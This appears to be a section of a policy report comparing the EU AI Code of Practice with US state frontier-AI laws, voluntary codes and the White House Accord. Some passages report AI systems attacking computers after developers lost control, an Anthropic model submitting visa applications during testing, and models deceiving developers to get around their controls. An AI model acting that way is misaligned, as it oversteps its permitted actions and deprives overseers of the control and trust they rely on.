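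The Office can also save itself and companies work by explaining what it will look for. The European Commission's report of 28 October 2026 does this for Commitment 8, on responsibility for risk. The Code divides that responsibility into four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It also requires companies to give the people in these jobs appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. But "appropriate" is open to interpretation, and a company could read the commitment as requiring only a document that names someone for each job.

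The report analyses this wording legally, then compares the measures with good practice in other industries where failures can kill people. It uses the results to set priorities for each measure and to produce a detailed checklist for the division of responsibilities.

This method suits a unit of 36 people. An official needs some time to judge whether the arrangements in a Framework are clear and the resources appropriate, but can check a list of specific points in minutes. Companies benefit too, particularly small ones without a governance department. The checklist restores some of the concreteness lost when the drafters dropped the performance indicators.

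The checklist also has drawbacks. Companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025 and received these more detailed expectations 15 months later. The checklist does not amend the Code, and a company that organises itself differently may still comply, but its lawyers will assume that officials will ask why. Practices from older industries may fit badly in a company that has 150 employees and reorganises twice a year. A company can also easily satisfy a checklist on paper, for example by appointing a risk monitor who has no staff and is not invited to launch meetings.

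The report partly guards against this by also covering resources and risk culture. The Office could do more by asking for one example of a decision that the risk monitor changed, which a company whose monitor has real influence could describe in a paragraph.

### The open letter of November 2026

In November the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to the EU's national leaders. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter argues that systemic risk changed fundamentally during 2026, because the latest models acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities and some systems attacked European computers after their developers lost control of them.

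According to Uuk's summary, the signatories want the Commission to enforce the Act and the Code in full. They want it to proceed to evaluations, removal from the market and fines if the answers to its requests warrant them. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as their use of computing power and their evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations. They ask the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. They expect European companies to benefit from these measures.

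The Commission's public statements from before the letter address part of it. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that officials insist the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans. Virkkunen has promised "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. There is little disagreement in principle on the international demand, because the EU already backs a plan by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. But the Commission's preference for dialogue first is hard to reconcile with the call for full escalation, and Virkkunen's promise does not provide any evaluators.

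The letter's strongest demand is for verification. The Office can make little use of its legal powers if it cannot tell a true report from a false one, and more staff would make every existing document more useful without requiring companies to write more. The call for fines and removals is harder to assess while the Office is still collecting answers. A first fine based on the July break-ins would probably lead to a long court case about the exemption for testing before release, and the Commission might lose. A false or evasive answer about a model already on the European market, if any company gave one, would make a better first case.

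## Codes and laws outside the EU, and the cost of overlap

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must provide safety documents to California as well as to the AI Office, and from January 2027 they will have duties in New York and Illinois too. Many large developers have also made voluntary safety promises to governments since 2023. The table lists the main instruments in the order they appeared and includes the EU rules for models with systemic risk for comparison.

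| Instrument | Who it covers | Binding? | Published framework | Incident reports to government | Outside audits or tests | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Developers of advanced AI that choose to take part | No | Risk policies, and answers to a common questionnaire | Encouraged, no deadline | Outside testing encouraged | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first | No | Yes, with a limit for intolerable risk | None | Outside assessment where appropriate | None |
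| UK AI security code (2025) | Developers and operators of any AI system | No | None | None | Independent security testers recommended | None |
| EU AI Act and Code (2025) | Models above 10^25 FLOP | The Act binds, the Code is optional | Summary, where necessary | 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluation, with exemptions | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Models above 10^26; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Yes | Yes | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | None | $1 million per violation |
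| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Same as California | From January 2027 | Yes | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as California | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yearly audit from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord (2026) | Six companies | No | Roadmap for safety controls | None | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None |

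### The early voluntary codes

The G7 governments issued their code in October 2023 and named it after the Hiroshima talks that produced it. Its 11 actions include testing models before release, publishing their abilities and limits, and sharing information about incidents. Since 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code, which consists of a common questionnaire. Anyone can read the answers online, but the OECD does not check whether they are true.

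At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to name the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. On paper this goes further than the EU Code, which requires companies only to define a risk tier that the model has not yet reached. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai all joined, although none of them has signed the whole EU Code. Some companies missed the deadline, and no authority could penalise them.

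The British code deals only with security. Its 13 principles, set out in AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), apply to developers of small image classifiers as well as to OpenAI. The principle on documentation improves on the EU's rules in two ways. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they give to others, so customers can check for tampering, whereas the EU's Model Documentation Form gives this proof only to the AI Office. They should also record the web address of every page they scrape and the date. This log is meant to help them find out later whether a poisoned page entered the training data, but they could also use it to produce the EU's list of domains in minutes.

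### Three state laws on one template

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers "frontier" models, whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework on ten topics, including risk thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the protection of model parameters. Within 30 days of a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments.

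California's law gives the public more information than the EU Code, whose signatories publish summaries only where necessary. But California's officials mostly see the same redacted documents as the public, so they get less information than the EU regulator.

SB 53 also covers models that a company never sells. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This partly fills the AI Act's gap in covering models before release.

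Smaller developers of frontier models must publish basic facts about each model and report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no product to sell yet would not need a framework, even though its model could be as dangerous as any other developer's.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was much stricter than the final one. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The final version has lower fines and no outside audits, but keeps the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed it in March 2026. The burden could still grow, because the new office that will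 supervise developers can add reporting requirements by regulation, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California and New York require developers to cover the same ten topics, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each one, while California requires only a description of how they "approach" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical despite this difference. A careful lawyer would write to New York's wording and use the same document in both states.

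Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law firm Akerman observes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its text before final passage, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and forbids the auditor and developer to have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass.

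Few companies face all these duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If each of the three state laws required one extra employee, at the €300,000 a year assumed in the earlier cost example, the total would be about 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with the full duties. A start-up with a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties under these laws, so overlap with them cannot explain why the Code is expensive for it.

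### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the EU Code, did not sign the accord.

In an agreement with the White House, major AI developers promised internal controls, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems, outside audits, and a review by an independent board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

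In December the companies agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they will set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so a company could meet every agreed date and still have no audit results a year later.

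The new structures need not add much work for a company that follows the EU Code. One board committee could meet both sets of requirements, and a company that has to hire an auditor anyway could choose one that meets the Illinois rules. The EU's outside evaluation is harder to combine with an audit, because the evaluator needs to know how to extract dangerous biological information from a model, while the auditor mainly needs to know how to check a company's records and controls.

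### One theft under three sets of rules

In the earlier timetable, a company discovers on 8 September 2027 that someone has stolen its model's parameters. Suppose that the model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and that the company's revenue exceeds $500 million, so the laws of California and New York also apply to it.

If a model's parameters are stolen but no one is killed or injured, the developer must file only one report, to the EU's AI Office within five days. California and New York count the theft as a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

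Now suppose the thieves use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon. The hospital restores its systems the next day, but a patient dies. On 20 September the company learns enough to believe that its model was involved. It has the following deadlines:

- 21 September: the police or another suitable authority, if more lives are at imminent risk (24 hours, under both state laws).
- 23 September: New York's new office (72 hours).
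- 30 September: the AI Office and, where applicable, the French authorities (ten days for a death).
- 5 October: California's Office of Emergency Services (15 days).

If the company is also subject to the Illinois law, it has 72 hours to report to that state's emergency agency and attorney general. The federal government may expect a report too. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force told laboratories in October 2026 to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force took its first action because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing.

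One report could cover most of these requirements. The two states' forms have the same four entries: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The AI Office also needs to know who suffered harm, what part the model played and how the company responded. If the company writes the EU report by 23 September, it can add a few sentences and send the same report to both states.

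Suppose establishing the facts takes six hours of staff time and completing each authority's own entries takes half an hour. Three separate reports would take 19.5 hours, and a shared one would take 7.5. Such a company could easily afford the extra 12 hours, but the staff writing the reports are also trying to stop the next attack.

There are limits to sharing. The company would reasonably want to put details of the security flaw in a confidential annex, because officials in both states may pass reports on to other parts of government. The EU Code also requires updates every four weeks and a final report, while the states allow but do not require the company to amend its first report. Sending the states the final EU report as well would take almost no extra work.

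The state laws also cover one kind of incident that the Code's reporting deadlines leave out. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even when nobody is harmed. This is close to a duty to report near misses, which the Code lacks. The requirement excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, so it is debatable whether it covers the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so OpenAI's duty to report to California probably depended on whether its models had deceived the company and on the test's purpose.

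### Doing the paperwork once

With mutual recognition, a regulator accepts compliance with somebody else's rules as compliance with its own. All three state laws provide for this, but only for federal rules. California and New York may designate a federal law or guidance document that has equivalent incident reporting. For Illinois to designate one, it must also require equivalent audits. None of the three states seems to have designated anything yet, and Congress has not passed a law that they could designate.

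New York has the best version of this clause. A developer that reports under federal rules must send the state a copy at the same time. California has no such requirement, so its officials could stop hearing about incidents. Sending a copy takes little time, so New York's developers would save nearly as much work as California's, and the state would lose no information.

The AI Act has no such clause for models, though a company that does not sign the Code can use its American documents as part of its own case for compliance. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would recognise the EU rules. A developer with a similar safety protocol would comply with the bill if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which in practice means the Code's safety chapter. But the bill is meant to protect developers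 from liability for disasters they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. That protection saves no paperwork and gives developers less reason to be careful, and recognition would be useful without it.

Common templates are closer to being in place. A company can already write one framework for California and New York, and OpenAI uses one public document for California and the EU. The G7 questionnaire is also in use, but it adds to the paperwork as long as no regulator accepts it in place of its own forms. A shared incident form, combining the EU's entries with the states' two extra ones, would be an easy next step because the authorities would not have to agree on which incidents companies must report.

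Cross-references save work in the same way. In California, a developer that includes the required information in a system card does not have to write a separate transparency report, and New York will have the same rule from January. The EU Code already lets a Model Report refer to information the AI Office has, so a company could send the Office its Californian documents once and refer to them in later reports.

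International standards could also reduce the work of determining what "adequate" means to each regulator. The British government intended its security code as the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body, which published a specification based on it in 2025. Companies can use that specification now, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, for which no harmonised standard exists. Standards also take years to write, so they suit settled matters such as access control better than tests for deception.

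If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 to match the states, most of the models now in its upper tier would drop out. Legislators should judge that change as a cut in duties, not only in duplicated paperwork. California could also move closer to the EU, since its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definitions, taking international standards into account.

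### Do companies follow the strictest rules or the lightest?

A developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so one demanding jurisdiction can set the standard for the rest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws have effectively become a national standard for this reason. The published frameworks partly support this. Meta refused to sign the EU Code, but by the summer of 2026 it had published a fuller framework, as had its main competitors. California law already required one by then. EU officials will also be able to read Illinois audit reports once they are online.

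The range of risks that companies' frameworks cover may follow the less demanding rules. California defines catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and other crimes, and loss of control. OpenAI's joint framework for California and the EU has no tiers for harmful manipulation, the one mandatory EU risk that California's definition leaves out. California's law, SB 53, probably did not cause this omission and at most gave OpenAI no reason to reverse it, because the company had already dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, five months before the state enacted the law.

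New York weakened its bill to bring it closer to California's law, but a few months later Illinois adopted the audits that New York had dropped.

All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but none of them sets a level of risk at which the developer must stop. A company that promises to pause at a certain level of danger can therefore be fined if it carries on, while one that promises only to "consider" pausing is much less likely to be fined. The fines are probably too small to explain why four large developers have weakened or dropped such pledges, since $1 million is only 0.01% of a company's annual revenue of $10 billion. Competition is a more likely cause, because some of the new pledges depend on what rivals do.

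Still, the incentive to promise less will grow in 2028, when auditors begin comparing what companies do with what they wrote in their frameworks. The EU Code creates a weaker form of this incentive, because the AI Office can object to where a company sets its limits. The states could reduce the incentive by borrowing from the Seoul commitments and requiring every framework to name a level of risk at which the company would stop. This would add about a paragraph to each framework and give auditors something definite to check.
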